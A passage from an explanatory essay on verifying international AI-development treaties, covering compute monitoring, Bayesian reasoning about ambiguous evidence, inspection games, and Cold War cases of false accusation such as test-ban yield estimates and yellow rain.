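The result also depends on an accurate record of the permitted work. When Kimpson left recordings of the idle chip out of that record, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97 percent of the time the chip was idle. An operator who forgot to declare some harmless task could therefore look like a persistent cheat. Corrupting the record can also keep the alarm off during real training, which is worse for everyone else. To test for some of these failures, Kimpson suggests running known training and checking whether the monitor reacts.

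*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a cruder comparison called power accounting, in which inspectors calculate how much electricity the declared chips should use and look for an excess that might come from undeclared ones. A hot summer or an old cooling system could also cause an excess. Parshall estimates that cooling adds between 30 and 110 percent to the power that the servers use, so inspectors couldn't detect 3 percent more chips unless they metered cooling separately.

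### Rerunning declared work

Inspectors could also pick a piece of work the operator has declared, rerun it on hardware they trust, and compare the results. A match shows that the declared program and data produce the declared output, but it does not show what the chips did during the rest of the day.

A mismatch between a computation and its rerun can have an innocent cause. Computers round numbers after each step, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). *DiFR* (2025) explains that the order of such sums can depend on how many requests a server is handling at that moment, and says checks across different machines will probably have to tolerate small discrepancies. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) also warns that a correct computation may not match its rerun exactly.

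Tolerating mismatches, however, gives a cheater an excuse. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) makes this point and argues that the excuse is avoidable for inference, since modern systems can reproduce an output exactly if the verifier knows the relevant conditions. This argument is compatible with allowing some tolerance. If a treaty required operators to record those conditions during inference, a mismatch would become much stronger evidence, and inspectors could raise a missing record early as a lapse.

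Training is harder to repeat. According to *SciCheck* (2026), two runs of the same procedure that start from different random numbers will produce different, equally valid models, so a complete rerun has no single correct result. Inspectors can instead rerun short stretches of training from a saved starting point, with the same data in the same order, and should get nearly the same numbers as the original run.

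### What people say, and what spies hear

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that inspectors work alongside staff in AI companies and question them about their work. It compares an unapproved training run there to a plane trying to take off without air-traffic control noticing. That may be right for a declared laboratory, but a secret one would have no inspectors to notice the run.

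For detecting secret projects, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists whistleblowers first. Its model is the US financial regulator's programme, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Rewards that large would presumably attract some false reports, and even an honest informant can be wrong about what a project is for. An engineer who sees a locked hall full of chips knows the chips are there, but is guessing if they report a training run. The chips might belong to a military system that the treaty permits, or to a bank.

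The paper also discusses lie detectors, but acknowledges that scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening. It suggests that weak signals could still prompt further investigation. That seems acceptable as long as nobody treats nervousness as proof of lying, since an innocent person may also be nervous when foreign officials ask about treason.

States can contribute intercepted messages, payment records and reports from their agents. These may show that a company rented chips or hired a particular group of researchers, but investigators usually have to infer the purpose, and permitted projects also rent chips and hire people. Researchers can measure how often a power sensor errs by testing it on known work, but there is no obvious way to test tips and intercepts like this. The treaty body may also have to take a government's word for where the material came from.

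### Why more inspection won't remove all doubt

A state can point to a building it has registered, but it has nothing to point to as proof that no unregistered building exists. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists this asymmetry and the trade-off between transparency and security among the challenges of verifying AI agreements. Daley argues that each problem makes the other worse.

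Daley imagines an agreement under which the United States and China must declare large training runs in advance. To check that a run stayed below the agreement's threshold, monitors might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what data passes between them. The answers would also reveal how fast the country could mobilise its computing power, which sites do national security work, and how a leading company organises its training. Daley contrasts missile silos, which are easy to recognise from a distance, with a fermenter that may hold beer, vaccines or biological agents. He places AI data centres between the two, since they are large and visible but can do permitted and prohibited work on the same machines.

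A government that fears espionage will limit what the monitors may see. These limits leave doubt about its compliance, which the other side's sceptics can cite when they demand stricter checks, and stricter checks increase the fear of espionage. Better analysis doesn't necessarily help, because software that finds more violations in the data can also find more secrets, including in data that a rival stored years earlier. For example, a power meter can reveal training through the rhythm of power use, but Kimpson and colleagues note that this rhythm depends on the size of the model and the hardware, among other things. A rival's analysts might therefore learn something about both from the same recording.

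Cryptography may weaken this connection. An article in Lawfare describes techniques that let one state run an agreed program on its private data and prove to another that the result is correct, without revealing the data. Daley agrees that such a protocol can limit disclosure, but says it cannot determine how much remaining risk Washington or Beijing should accept. The protocol also needs data, and nobody has provided any about the telecoms building.

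Daley proposes monitoring systems that separate the answer about compliance from other information and let the inspected state check what the monitors collected and kept. He also wants the parties to jointly test what each system detects and what it leaks, and to publish the range of uncertainty without revealing how to evade detection. He writes that "we will not prove the negative" and expects these measures to slow the cycle without breaking it.

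His argument is based on the history of arms control rather than on any trial with AI, and it assumes that both governments want some monitoring. It also applies more to some kinds of evidence than to others. A chip count reveals how much computing power a country has, which is sensitive, but it reveals far less than a continuous record of what the chips are doing. A government with nothing to hide could therefore agree to a very thorough inventory before deciding how much else to show.

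## How much ambiguous evidence proves

Suppose a treaty body tests for undeclared data centres by measuring how steadily a building draws electricity. The test comes out positive at 90 percent of illegal sites and 5 percent of innocent ones, and it has just come out positive at the telecoms building. If only 1 in 100 buildings like it is illegal, the chance that this one is illegal is about 15 percent, not the 90 or 95 percent that the test's accuracy might suggest. These numbers are illustrative, but a gap like the one between 95 and 15 percent is typical when violations are rare.

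### From a test result to a probability

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. It is easiest to use with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The prior, meaning the odds that the state cheated before considering the evidence, is 1 to 99 here. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the state cheated than if it complied, which is 90 / 5 = 18. Multiplying the prior by this ratio gives odds of 18 to 99, or a probability of 18 / 117, about 15 percent.

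Counting buildings gives the same answer. Out of 10,000 buildings, 100 are illegal, and 90 of those test positive. Of the 9,900 legal buildings, 495 also test positive, so most of the buildings that test positive are legal. A negative result would have lowered the probability that a building is illegal from 1 percent to about 0.1 percent.

People make the same mistake with software that detects AI-written essays. When a detector reports "98% AI-generated", most readers take this as the chance that an AI wrote the essay, according to *Who Wrote This?* (2026). In its example, where 1 percent of essays are AI-written and the detector wrongly flags 5 percent of the others, only about 16 percent of the flagged essays came from an AI.

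O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, applied the formula to arms control. He complains that officials talk of "detecting" violations as if evidence were a plain yes or no. In 1979 Harold Brown, the US defence secretary, described a scale that rated verification only by the chance of detecting a violation, and counted anything above 90 percent as "high confidence". A government could score 100 percent on that scale by accusing everybody, so judging a test also requires knowing how often it leads to false accusations.

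### Two signals, or one signal twice

Now suppose an engineer reports seeing racks of AI chips in the telecoms building, and such tips are as reliable as the power test. If the two signals are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. The odds become 18 × 18 = 324 to 99, and the probability rises from 15 to about 77 percent.

The two signals are independent if they go wrong for unrelated reasons. If the engineer never entered the building and was repeating a news story about its power bills, the tip adds nothing and the probability stays near 15 percent. It also stays there if three governments submit reports that all trace back to this engineer. A treaty body therefore needs to know where each piece of evidence came from.

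Many signals are partly dependent. A real telephone exchange draws power steadily and needs a lot of cooling, so steady power records and cooling units on the roof often have the same innocent explanation. Suppose 90 percent of illegal sites with steady power have such cooling, as do half of the innocent sites with steady power. The cooling would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.8 and would raise the probability that the site is illegal from 15 to 25 percent. An analyst who treated the two signals as independent and equally strong would put it at 77 percent.

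The IAEA's safeguards glossary distinguishes random error, which shrinks when inspectors repeat a measurement, from systematic error, which does not. If a meter is badly calibrated, a hundred readings from it will all be wrong in the same way. Similarly, the Cold War analysts who mistook earthquakes for nuclear explosions would not have corrected their mistake by checking the same seismograph again.

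### Watching many sites

A treaty body would monitor many sites at once. If a country has 200 sites, all of them compliant, a test with a 5 percent false alarm rate will produce about 10 false alarms. The chance of getting none is roughly 1 in 28,000.

The number of buildings checked doesn't change what an alarm means for any one of them. A building with a 1 percent prior probability of being illegal is still 15 percent likely to be illegal after an alarm. But the number matters a great deal for the claim that the country is cheating somewhere. An honest country with 200 sites would average 10 alarms, while a country with one illegal site among its 200 would average about 11. The presence of alarms is therefore almost worthless as evidence against the country, although a minister could make any one of them sound damning at a press conference. A minister who does so should be asked how many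 other buildings the analysts checked.

The body would usually do better to keep the sensitive test and check each alarm with a different, independent one than to make the first test stricter. If the second test also has a 5 percent false alarm rate, it would cut the ten false alarms to an average of 0.5. To keep the chance of any false alarm among 200 innocent sites to 5 percent with a single test, the body would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 4,000 per site, and a test that strict would probably miss many real violations.

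### How sure is sure enough?

A probability doesn't tell a treaty body what to do. That also depends on what each error would cost. Call the probability that the state cheated p, the cost of a false accusation C_false, and the cost of a missed violation C_missed. If the body accuses, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. If it stays silent, its expected cost is p × C_missed. Accusing is the better choice when the first of these costs is smaller, which rearranges to:

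p > C_false / (C_false + C_missed)

If a false accusation and a missed violation are equally harmful (a ratio of 1:1), the body should accuse when the probability of a violation exceeds 50 percent. If a missed violation is nine times as harmful (1:9), the threshold drops to 10 percent. If a false accusation is nineteen times as harmful (19:1), it rises to 95 percent. A single positive test at the telecoms building, which gives a probability of 15 percent, would justify an accusation only at 1:9. Two independent signals, which give 77 percent, would justify one at 1:9 and 1:1 but not at 19:1. Lawyers usually express such thresholds in words, such as "beyond reasonable doubt".

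O'Neill writes the rule with four values, one for each combination of cheating or complying and accusing or not. The cost of a missed violation is the difference between the value of accusing a guilty state and the value of leaving it alone. If an accusation would change nothing, that difference is small, however terrible the violation. The IAEA's 2003 report on North Korea may have been an example, since the UN had still not acted about two years later. When a treaty is weakly enforced, there is therefore less to gain from accusing a state on thin evidence.

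In a body that votes, the voting rule also works as a threshold. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (Aambø 2026) describes a trade-off between credible deterrence and the risk of escalation in coalitions that must decide together whether to retaliate. Suppose four governments each judge a case independently, with the error rates of the power test. If one vote is enough to accuse, they will accuse about 19 percent of innocent states. If they must be unanimous, they will accuse almost no innocent states but will miss about a third of the violations. When all four are reading the same intelligence file, their judgments are hardly independent, and the voting rule matters much less.

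### When a missed violation could be a catastrophe

People who expect superintelligence to cause human extinction can use the same formula to argue for acting on very weak evidence. If a missed violation is 999 times as bad as a false accusation, the threshold is 0.1 percent. O'Neill recognises that a government that dreads one outcome enough may be ready to accuse above some very low probability, so that even a 50/50 case leaves it in no doubt about how to act. The arithmetic is sound, and pointing out that the evidence is weak doesn't answer the argument, because the people making it already accept that.

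This argument would justify too many accusations. The prior for the telecoms building was 1 percent, so with a threshold of 0.1 percent the treaty body should have accused its government before running any test, along with the government of every country that has a similar building. O'Neill points out that always accusing would never miss a violation, but the treaty would collapse. If the treaty is preventing a catastrophe, a false accusation can also lead to one, and the ratio is nowhere near 1:999.

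In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models two rival countries that agree to pause AI development. In the worked example, the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one secretly advances, and 40 percent if both race. A country that catches its rival cheating restarts its own programme. Gan assumes that every finding of cheating is correct, so neither country restarts by mistake.

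In Gan's example, each country values a mutual pause at 2.5, a race at 1.0, and waiting while the other advances at 0.6. If a wrongly accused country would restart too, a false finding turns a pause into a race, and the accuser loses 1.5. It loses 0.4 by missing a real violation. The threshold is then 1.5 / 1.9, or about 79 percent, so even two independent signals would fall just short. Gan chose these values for illustration, and others would give a very different threshold. If the accuser would respond to a finding by shutting down the rival's project instead of racing it, a missed violation would do far more harm. But someone who fears extinction still has to consider what an accusation would lead to, as well as what the suspect might be building.

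### Why inspect before accusing

A treaty body can also send inspectors, which is a much less serious step than accusing a state. If sending them to an innocent site does 1 unit of harm and failing to send them to a guilty one does 99, the body should send them whenever the probability of guilt exceeds 1 percent. The telecoms building, at 15 percent, is well above that threshold. A missile strike on the same building might require a probability of 95 percent or more. Under this rule, "credible" in MIRI's draft would have to mean something different for inspections than for strikes.

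An inspection is also useful because its result is usually much clearer than the evidence that prompted it. Suppose inspectors find the chips in 95 percent of illegal buildings and wrongly report them in only 1 innocent building out of 1,000. If they report chips in the telecoms building, the probability of a violation rises from 15 to more than 99 percent, and if they find nothing, it falls to about 1 percent. O'Neill gives a similar example from nuclear testing, in which a treaty lets inspectors drill for radioactivity wherever seismographs indicate an explosion. Drilling would cut false alarms almost to zero, although the system might still miss some tests.

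Asking privately does even less harm. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein et al., 2026) draws this lesson from the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which collapsed in 2019 after Washington and Moscow accused each other of violations that their joint commission could not resolve. The paper argues that the two sides' positions can harden once such a dispute becomes public, so states should raise concerns early and, where possible, in confidence. In the formula, a public charge therefore counts as more harmful than a private question, even when the wording is the same.

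But inspections are limited, and the ten false alarms from 200 innocent sites would use up half the yearly quota in MIRI's draft. O'Neill recounts how the dispute over test-ban inspections, in which Washington demanded seven a year and Moscow offered three, drew in several leading game theorists, because each visit spent on a suspicious tremor leaves fewer to deter the next violation. An inspection can also come too late. If a prohibited training run takes a day and the inspectors need a week, the decision should account for the harm of waiting. That harm doesn't make the evidence any stronger, but it is a reason to make inspections faster or to have the suspect chips switched off in the meantime.

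### How nuclear inspectors set error rates in advance

Nuclear inspectors have long experience in deciding how often they can accept being wrong. At a plant that handles nuclear material in bulk, they compare the recorded amount of material with the measured amount. The difference, called material unaccounted for, is almost never exactly zero, because every measurement has some error. Inspectors must therefore judge whether the difference is larger than measurement error can plausibly explain.

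The IAEA estimates the standard deviation of the difference, a measure of how much it would vary if nobody had taken anything. It typically treats a difference as significant if it is more than two or three standard deviations from zero. The threshold depends on the false alarm probability, which the agency chooses before running the test. The glossary gives 1 percent as an example and says the aim is to limit the number of false anomalies inspectors must investigate.

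Suppose someone steals 8 kilograms of plutonium from a plant where the standard deviation is 3 kilograms. The IAEA calls 8 kilograms a "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which one can no longer rule out a bomb. If the alarm goes off at two standard deviations, or 6 kilograms, the inspectors have about a 75 percent chance of noticing the theft, and an honest plant has about a 2 percent chance of a false alarm. If it goes off at three, or 9 kilograms, the chance of a false alarm drops to about 0.1 percent, but the chance of noticing the theft also drops, to 37 percent.

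Inspectors also decide in advance how many items to check. The IAEA's formula for the sample size is

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

where N is the number of items, β the acceptable chance of missing the theft, and D the number of items a thief would have to empty. Suppose a store holds 300 containers with 2 kilograms of plutonium each, so that a thief must empty four to get 8 kilograms. For a 90 percent chance of picking at least one of the four, inspectors must check 132 containers. For 50 percent they need 48, and for 20 percent only 17. The agency uses all three levels and calls them high, medium and low. The formula assumes that the inspectors recognise an empty container when they measure it, and a thief who skims a little from every container calls for more precise measurements.

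These targets began as rough judgments. An advisory group proposed numbers for them in 1977 and, according to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, carefully described them as provisional guidelines, not requirements. The error estimates have a firmer basis. For *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022), the IAEA drew on more than 30 years of paired measurements, in which an inspector and the plant's operator measured the same material.

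An AI treaty body would start with no such data, and it would need to know how much chip counts vary in honest countries to judge whether a shortfall is alarming. A 3 percent shortfall is a clear alarm if the standard deviation of those counts is 1 percent, but unremarkable if it is 2 percent. The body could collect paired counts from its first day, and it would be wise to treat early alarms with caution until it had enough paired counts.

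Even a good statistical test doesn't give the probability of cheating. If a test has a 1 percent false alarm probability, 1 percent of honest plants will set it off, but a plant that sets it off is not necessarily 99 percent likely to be guilty. O'Neill notes that many technical studies calculate only how unlikely the evidence would be if the state had complied, and infer guilt when that figure is low. That inference works only if the evidence would be reasonably likely had the state cheated. The IAEA is careful on this point, and says in its glossary that significant differences between an operator's figures and an inspector's indicate possible diversion and "require further investigation".

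Setting the error rates in advance also protects the accused state, because a treaty body that could choose its threshold after seeing the result might be strict with a rival and lenient with an ally.

### A state that knows the test

A government planning to cheat will study how inspectors test for violations, which the discussion of tests so far has not taken into account. Game theorists have studied this problem since the 1960s as "inspection games". *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) defines such a game as a mathematical model in which an inspector checks whether a party is keeping to a legal obligation that the party may want to break. The aim is to find an inspection scheme that ideally makes the party comply, assuming that it would plan any violation strategically. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) distinguishes this from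 quality control, where faults are accidents and nobody is trying to hide them.

The power test's 90 percent detection rate is the figure most likely to fall. Suppose cheaters learn about the test and disguise their power use, so that the test catches only 30 percent of them. The likelihood ratio of a positive result falls from 18 to 6, and the telecoms building is then only about 6 percent likely to be illegal. A negative result is almost no evidence of compliance, because 70 percent of cheaters would also get one.

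A state may even be able to exploit the limit on false alarms. *Cerium ruthenium low-energy antineutrino measurements for safeguarding military naval reactors* (2021) considers detectors that would monitor a naval reactor from outside. To protect military secrets, the host may vary the distance between reactor and detector within a set range, which masks the reactor's power. Because the inspectors must keep false positives below 5 percent, the host can choose distances that force them to set the alarm level as high as possible, which gives it the best chance of diverting material unnoticed. In the study, the inspectors plan for this worst case. A data centre operator could try to do the same by running unusual but permitted work that sets off false alarms until the inspectors make their monitor less sensitive.

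A cheater can also choose where to cheat. If inspectors would catch 95 percent of violations at declared data centres but only 20 percent at hidden ones, a rational government will build a hidden one, so the whole system is about 20 percent effective. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* makes this argument. It adds the caveats that cheating may be more expensive in some places than in others and that a state might spread small violations over several. Money may not be much of an obstacle, since *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* plans for states that spend billions of dollars on defeating verification.

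The chance of detection needed to deter a violation depends on what a state stands to gain and lose. *Timely inspection and deterrence* counts a violation as deterred when a state expects to gain less from it than from complying. In the simplest case, a state gains G if it cheats successfully, loses L if it is caught, and gets nothing for complying. It is then deterred if the chance of detection exceeds G / (G + L), which is 50 percent when G and L are equal. False accusations raise this threshold because they make complying less attractive. If a compliant state has a 20 percent chance of being falsely accused and losing L, the threshold for equal G and L rises to 60 percent.

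Gan's example requires an even lower detection rate, about 32 percent in time for a response to help. But at that level a country that cheats anyway succeeds 68 percent of the time. Cutting this to 5 percent would take about eight times as much monitoring, far more than either country in the example would pay for. The monitoring required also grows during a pause, because both countries keep adding chips. At the start, a secret programme would need 12 months to overtake the paused leader, but after two years it would need less than six. The monitoring that caught 32 percent of cheaters in time would then catch about 17 percent.

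An inspector can also gain by announcing a strategy and binding itself to it. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) includes this role in the theory. O'Neill is sceptical, because the inspector would sometimes have to make an accusation it did not believe, and a sensible government would back out. He allows that some mechanism might force it to keep its word. A treaty could do this by making an inspection automatic after a certain kind of alarm. That promise would be easier to keep than a promise to accuse, because inspectors can visit a state without believing it is guilty.

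O'Neill's most surprising result is that better monitoring can make a positive test weaker evidence of cheating. In one example, a poor test detects 30 percent of violations and wrongly implicates 20 percent of innocent states, while a better one detects 76 percent and wrongly implicates 10 percent. Because states know the test has improved, the probability of cheating falls from 53 to 12 percent. As a result, a state implicated by the better test is only 50 percent likely to have cheated, compared with 63 percent under the poor test. The inspecting government is still better off overall, since there is much less cheating. Officials in the Reagan administration had called for verification that left as little ambiguity as possible, which on this argument was the wrong goal.

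### Disputed priors

The prior in that example comes from the model, but in a real dispute governments have to supply it themselves, and it can matter more than the evidence. The table applies the illustrative power test and tip, each with a likelihood ratio of 18, to four priors.

| Probability of a violation before the evidence | After one signal | After two independent signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 24% |
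| 1% | 15% | 77% |
| 10% | 67% | 97% |
| 30% | 89% | 99% |

If one government puts the probability of a violation at 0.1 percent before a test and another puts it at 30 percent, both can reason correctly from the same positive result and end up at 2 and 89 percent. O'Neill argues that a prior estimate is not necessarily a prejudice, since it may rest on experience of the other side's aims and political culture. He gives an example of such disagreement from the 1980s, when the Reagan administration listed twelve actual or likely Soviet violations of arms agreements and the Arms Control Association answered them point by point. By his count, six of the twelve disputes were mainly about facts, such as whether the anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk was evidence of a weapons facility. He adds that opponents of arms control sometimes made accusations in the hope of weakening the treaties.

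Priors can be hard to set even when nobody has a motive to skew them. In 1979 an American satellite recorded a flash near southern Africa that looked like a nuclear test. Some commentators doubted it was one because the sea there was too rough to be a likely test site. But a government that wanted to hide a test might choose such a place for that reason. In O'Neill's model the doubters are right, because cheating becomes less likely as it becomes harder, and the observer should then demand more evidence. The model gives this answer only because it assumes that the cheater did not choose the extra difficulty as a disguise.

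For a treaty body, using Bayes' rule openly is harder politically than mathematically. Its members would have to say publicly that they think one country is, for example, ten times as likely to cheat as another. The accused country would call this discrimination, and might be right. Leaving these prior estimates out of the analysis doesn't solve the problem, because members will still have them in mind when they vote.

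The same difficulty arises in nuclear safeguards when deciding how to divide inspections among countries. *Deterrence, technology, and the sensible distribution of arms control verification resources* proposes a formal, quantitative method on the grounds that the non-proliferation treaty originally stressed objectivity. The IAEA now tailors its inspections to each state, but its glossary limits the basis for doing so to six factors based on factual information, including the state's nuclear capabilities, the quality of its accounting and how well it has cooperated. A country's alliances and form of government are not on the list. These factors guide the planning of inspections, where a mistaken suspicion leads to an extra visit, and letting them influence a finding of breach would be riskier.

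A treaty body could also avoid choosing a prior by having its technical staff report how strong the evidence is and letting each member apply its own prior. If an accusation requires a 50 percent probability of a violation, one signal with a likelihood ratio of 18 justifies it only for a member whose prior was above about 5 percent. With two independent signals of that strength, a prior of about 0.3 percent is enough. Members would then have to say whether they thought the accused was that likely to cheat before they saw the evidence, and why. The staff's figures would also be open to dispute, because no state has yet cheated on an AI treaty and nobody knows how often a real violation would be accompanied by a steady power bill or a talkative engineer.

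## Faulty measurements that led to false accusations

A likelihood ratio is only useful if somebody knows what readings an instrument gives when a state complies. In the 1980s the US government twice accused the Soviet Union of breaking arms agreements, once because of seismograph measurements and once because of measurements taken from leaves. Nobody had properly tested what either set of measurements would look like if the Soviet Union were complying.

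### Estimating a bomb's size from its tremor

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Washington and Moscow signed in 1974 and began to observe in 1976, limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. Neither side had inspectors at the other's test sites. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) describes how American analysts used seismic waves to estimate a test's yield, the energy it released. They averaged the strength of the waves at stations around the world into a magnitude, a logarithmic measure, and converted it to kilotons with a formula fitted to explosions of known size.

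Those known explosions were American tests in Nevada and French ones in the Sahara. The Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the US Congress, explained in 1988 that hot and possibly half-molten rock deep under Nevada absorbs much of a wave's energy, while the old, cold rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits it well. A Soviet bomb therefore looked bigger from a distance than an American bomb of the same size. An early sign of the problem came in 1965, when the United States exploded an 80-kiloton bomb in Alaska and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

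Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, give the formula for large explosions in Nevada:

log₁₀(yield in kilotons) = 1.25 × magnitude − 4.95

The largest Soviet tests under the treaty reached a magnitude of about 6.2. An analyst must subtract a correction for the rock at the test site from the magnitude before converting it to a yield. Without the correction, the yield comes out at 630 kilotons, more than four times the limit. Subtracting 0.45, Evernden and Marsh's best estimate for the Kazakh site, lowers it to about 173 kilotons.

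More than one method supported this correction. Hot rock weakens seismic waves that travel through the earth but has little effect on the long waves that travel along its surface. For 33 Soviet tests, the Nevada formula gave yields three to four times as high as the surface waves did, and a correction of about 0.45 for the Kazakh site made the two estimates agree. Wave travel times to a Soviet station near the site suggested the same figure.

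### A cautious correction

The air force centre that monitored Soviet tests began reporting yields well above 150 kilotons in 1976. A year later its scientific panel agreed unanimously that the estimates needed correcting, but recommended only about half the correction the data suggested. Evernden and Marsh put the official correction at 0.2 magnitude units. With that correction, a magnitude of 6.2 still converts to about 355 kilotons.

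According to van der Vink and Paine, the panel wanted to be fairly sure that it never underestimated a Soviet test. That preference is defensible, but the panel built it into the measurement, so anyone who read the result as a best estimate would see violations that might not exist. Analysts should report the most probable value and its range, and let the treaty body decide how cautious to be when it sets the threshold for an accusation.

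Between 1981 and 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. In June 1988 the director of the US arms control agency treated uncertainty about Soviet compliance as evidence of violations. He told Congress that the United States could not yet verify compliance beyond reasonable doubt, and added, "That is why we say that it is likely the Soviets are violating".

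Even a perfect correction would have left random error. If a method is accurate to within a factor of two, 95 percent of its readings for a 150-kiloton test will fall between 75 and 300 kilotons, and about half will exceed the 150-kiloton limit. The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests could appear to exceed the limit, depending on the method. About as many American tests appeared to exceed it when analysts applied the same methods to them. An accuser can likewise apply its methods to its own records before making a public accusation.

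Some critics thought the correction was the mistake. *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, published in 1984 by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, called any such assumption "at best an educated guess" and said the Carter administration had adopted it rather than challenge Moscow. It also made a better argument, that signals from the same site share the same bias, so analysts can compare them very accurately. The largest magnitudes did rise from 5.8 to 6.2 in the years after 1976, so yields roughly tripled whatever the size of the correction. But tripling from 55 kilotons would end close to the limit, while tripling from 200 would end far above it. To tell which had happened, somebody had to measure a Soviet explosion of known size.

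### The joint tests of 1988

The treaty required each side to give the other the yields of two past tests from every geologically distinct area, but only after ratification. The US Senate withheld its consent partly because it distrusted the yield estimates, so the exchange that could have improved them did not take place until June 1988. Many experts doubted that the exchange would have settled much, because the treaty gave neither side a way to check the other's figures.

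Later that year the two governments exploded one bomb in Nevada and one in Kazakhstan. Both sides measured both explosions on site, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. The Americans preferred a method called CORRTEX, in which technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and how fast the cable shortens indicates the yield.

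In Kazakhstan, the American equipment measured the explosion at 115 kilotons and the Soviet equipment at 122, which matched the estimates from corrected seismic formulas. *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR* (Sykes, 1991) relied on a New York Times report for the two measurements because the official figures were still secret. Now that yields are known at both sites, seismologists can fit a separate formula to each. According to the two formulas that the National Academies quote, a 150-kiloton test in Kazakhstan would have the same seismic magnitude as a test of about 420 kilotons in Nevada.

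In the Nevada test, CORRTEX measured the American bomb at 155 to 163 kilotons, an apparent violation, while distant Soviet seismographs measured it at 140. The State Department declared that the test had respected the limit. It was probably right, since CORRTEX is accurate only to within about 30 percent. But the Office of Technology Assessment had already found that every Soviet test was also consistent with the limit, given a similar allowance for error and a proper correction for the rock at the test site.

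The formula had produced the large excesses in the early estimates, but calibration could not rule out small ones. Sykes still found five tests between 1976 and mid-1988 with best estimates of 157 to 170 kilotons. He considered them consistent with compliance, but said the method could not determine whether a test had exceeded the limit by 10 percent or less. The treaty also tolerated one or two slight, unintended excesses a year. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test-Ban Treaty* (1990) ruled out any major violation and found the record consistent with either compliance or a few slight breaches. By then the government's annual report had dropped the word "likely".

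An AI treaty could avoid the delay by requiring calibration when a state joins, with both sides taking their own measurements.

### Yellow rain

On 13 September 1981, Alexander Haig, the US secretary of state, announced in West Berlin that his government had "physical evidence" of toxin warfare in Southeast Asia. The alleged toxins were trichothecenes, which certain moulds produce. Refugees from Laos, most of them Hmong, had described aircraft spraying a yellow substance that fell like rain and made people ill. The United States blamed the Soviet Union, which denied the charge.

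*Yellow Rain* (Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson, 1987) reconstructs the case, largely from American government documents. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist, was a leading critic of the charge, so the account is not neutral, but the documents themselves damage the charge. When Haig made the accusation, his physical evidence was one Minnesota laboratory's analysis of one sample of leaves and stems from Cambodia. Nobody had repeated the analysis. The sample had come with a note that mould was growing on it. A State Department doctor who had examined the supposed victims blamed malaria or other natural diseases, and possibly battle fatigue. Army intelligence staff thought it "ill-advised" to release the result without further tests, but heard that it would be released anyway.

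The Minnesota laboratory went on to report trichothecenes in four more environmental samples and in blood, urine or tissue from about 20 people, and a laboratory at Rutgers University found them in a yellow powder. Government laboratories then tried to confirm the finding. The US Army tested more than 80 samples from alleged attacks and found no trichothecenes in any from Laos or Cambodia, including a powder in which the Minnesota laboratory had reported relatively large amounts. Britain's defence laboratory at Porton Down tested part of the same powder and about 70 other samples, and found none. French and Swedish defence laboratories found none either. Robinson and colleagues explain that the technique all the laboratories used can easily give false positives without rigorous precautions, which the first laboratories had not taken.

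Even a correct positive result would have meant little unless investigators knew how often the toxins occurred naturally in the region. The administration insisted that they did not, but investigators had tested only 16 control samples from outside the areas of alleged attack, and had collected at least nine of those in a different season from the positive samples. All 16 were clean, but if 5 percent of ordinary vegetation carried the toxins, 16 samples would all be clean 44 percent of the time. At that rate, a 95 percent chance of finding at least one positive would have required 59 samples. When Canadian scientists later tested the blood of 270 people in Thailand, they found trichothecenes in five who had not been near any alleged attack. Porton Down found them in Thai food crops.

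### The bees

In January 1982, a British scientist put a sample of the yellow material under an ordinary microscope and found that it was almost entirely pollen. Scientists eventually examined more than 50 samples, and every one consisted mainly of pollen. American officials replied that the Soviets must have added the pollen on purpose, and one army analyst called the material a "very clever mixture".

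Thomas Seeley, a bee expert at Yale, proposed that the spots were the faeces of wild honeybees. The pollen grains were empty husks, as they are after bees digest them, and they came from plants that grow in Southeast Asia. In March 1984 Seeley, Meselson and a Thai colleague tested this explanation by going to Thailand to see whether bees there defecate in showers large enough to pass for spray. According to a newspaper story of the time, *Scientists call “yellow rain” claim a lot of old bee faeces*, one shower that hit Meselson lasted five minutes and left about 200 spots per square metre.

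The interviews also lacked controls. Until late 1983 the interviewers mostly chose refugees who said they had witnessed chemical attacks, and did not look for others from the same places who could confirm or contradict them. A government team that worked more systematically spoke to a former resistance leader who had lived for eight years on the mountain where most of the reported attacks in Laos took place, and he had seen none. Of 217 medical interviews collected by 1984, only five matched the set of symptoms that Haig's department had described to Congress.

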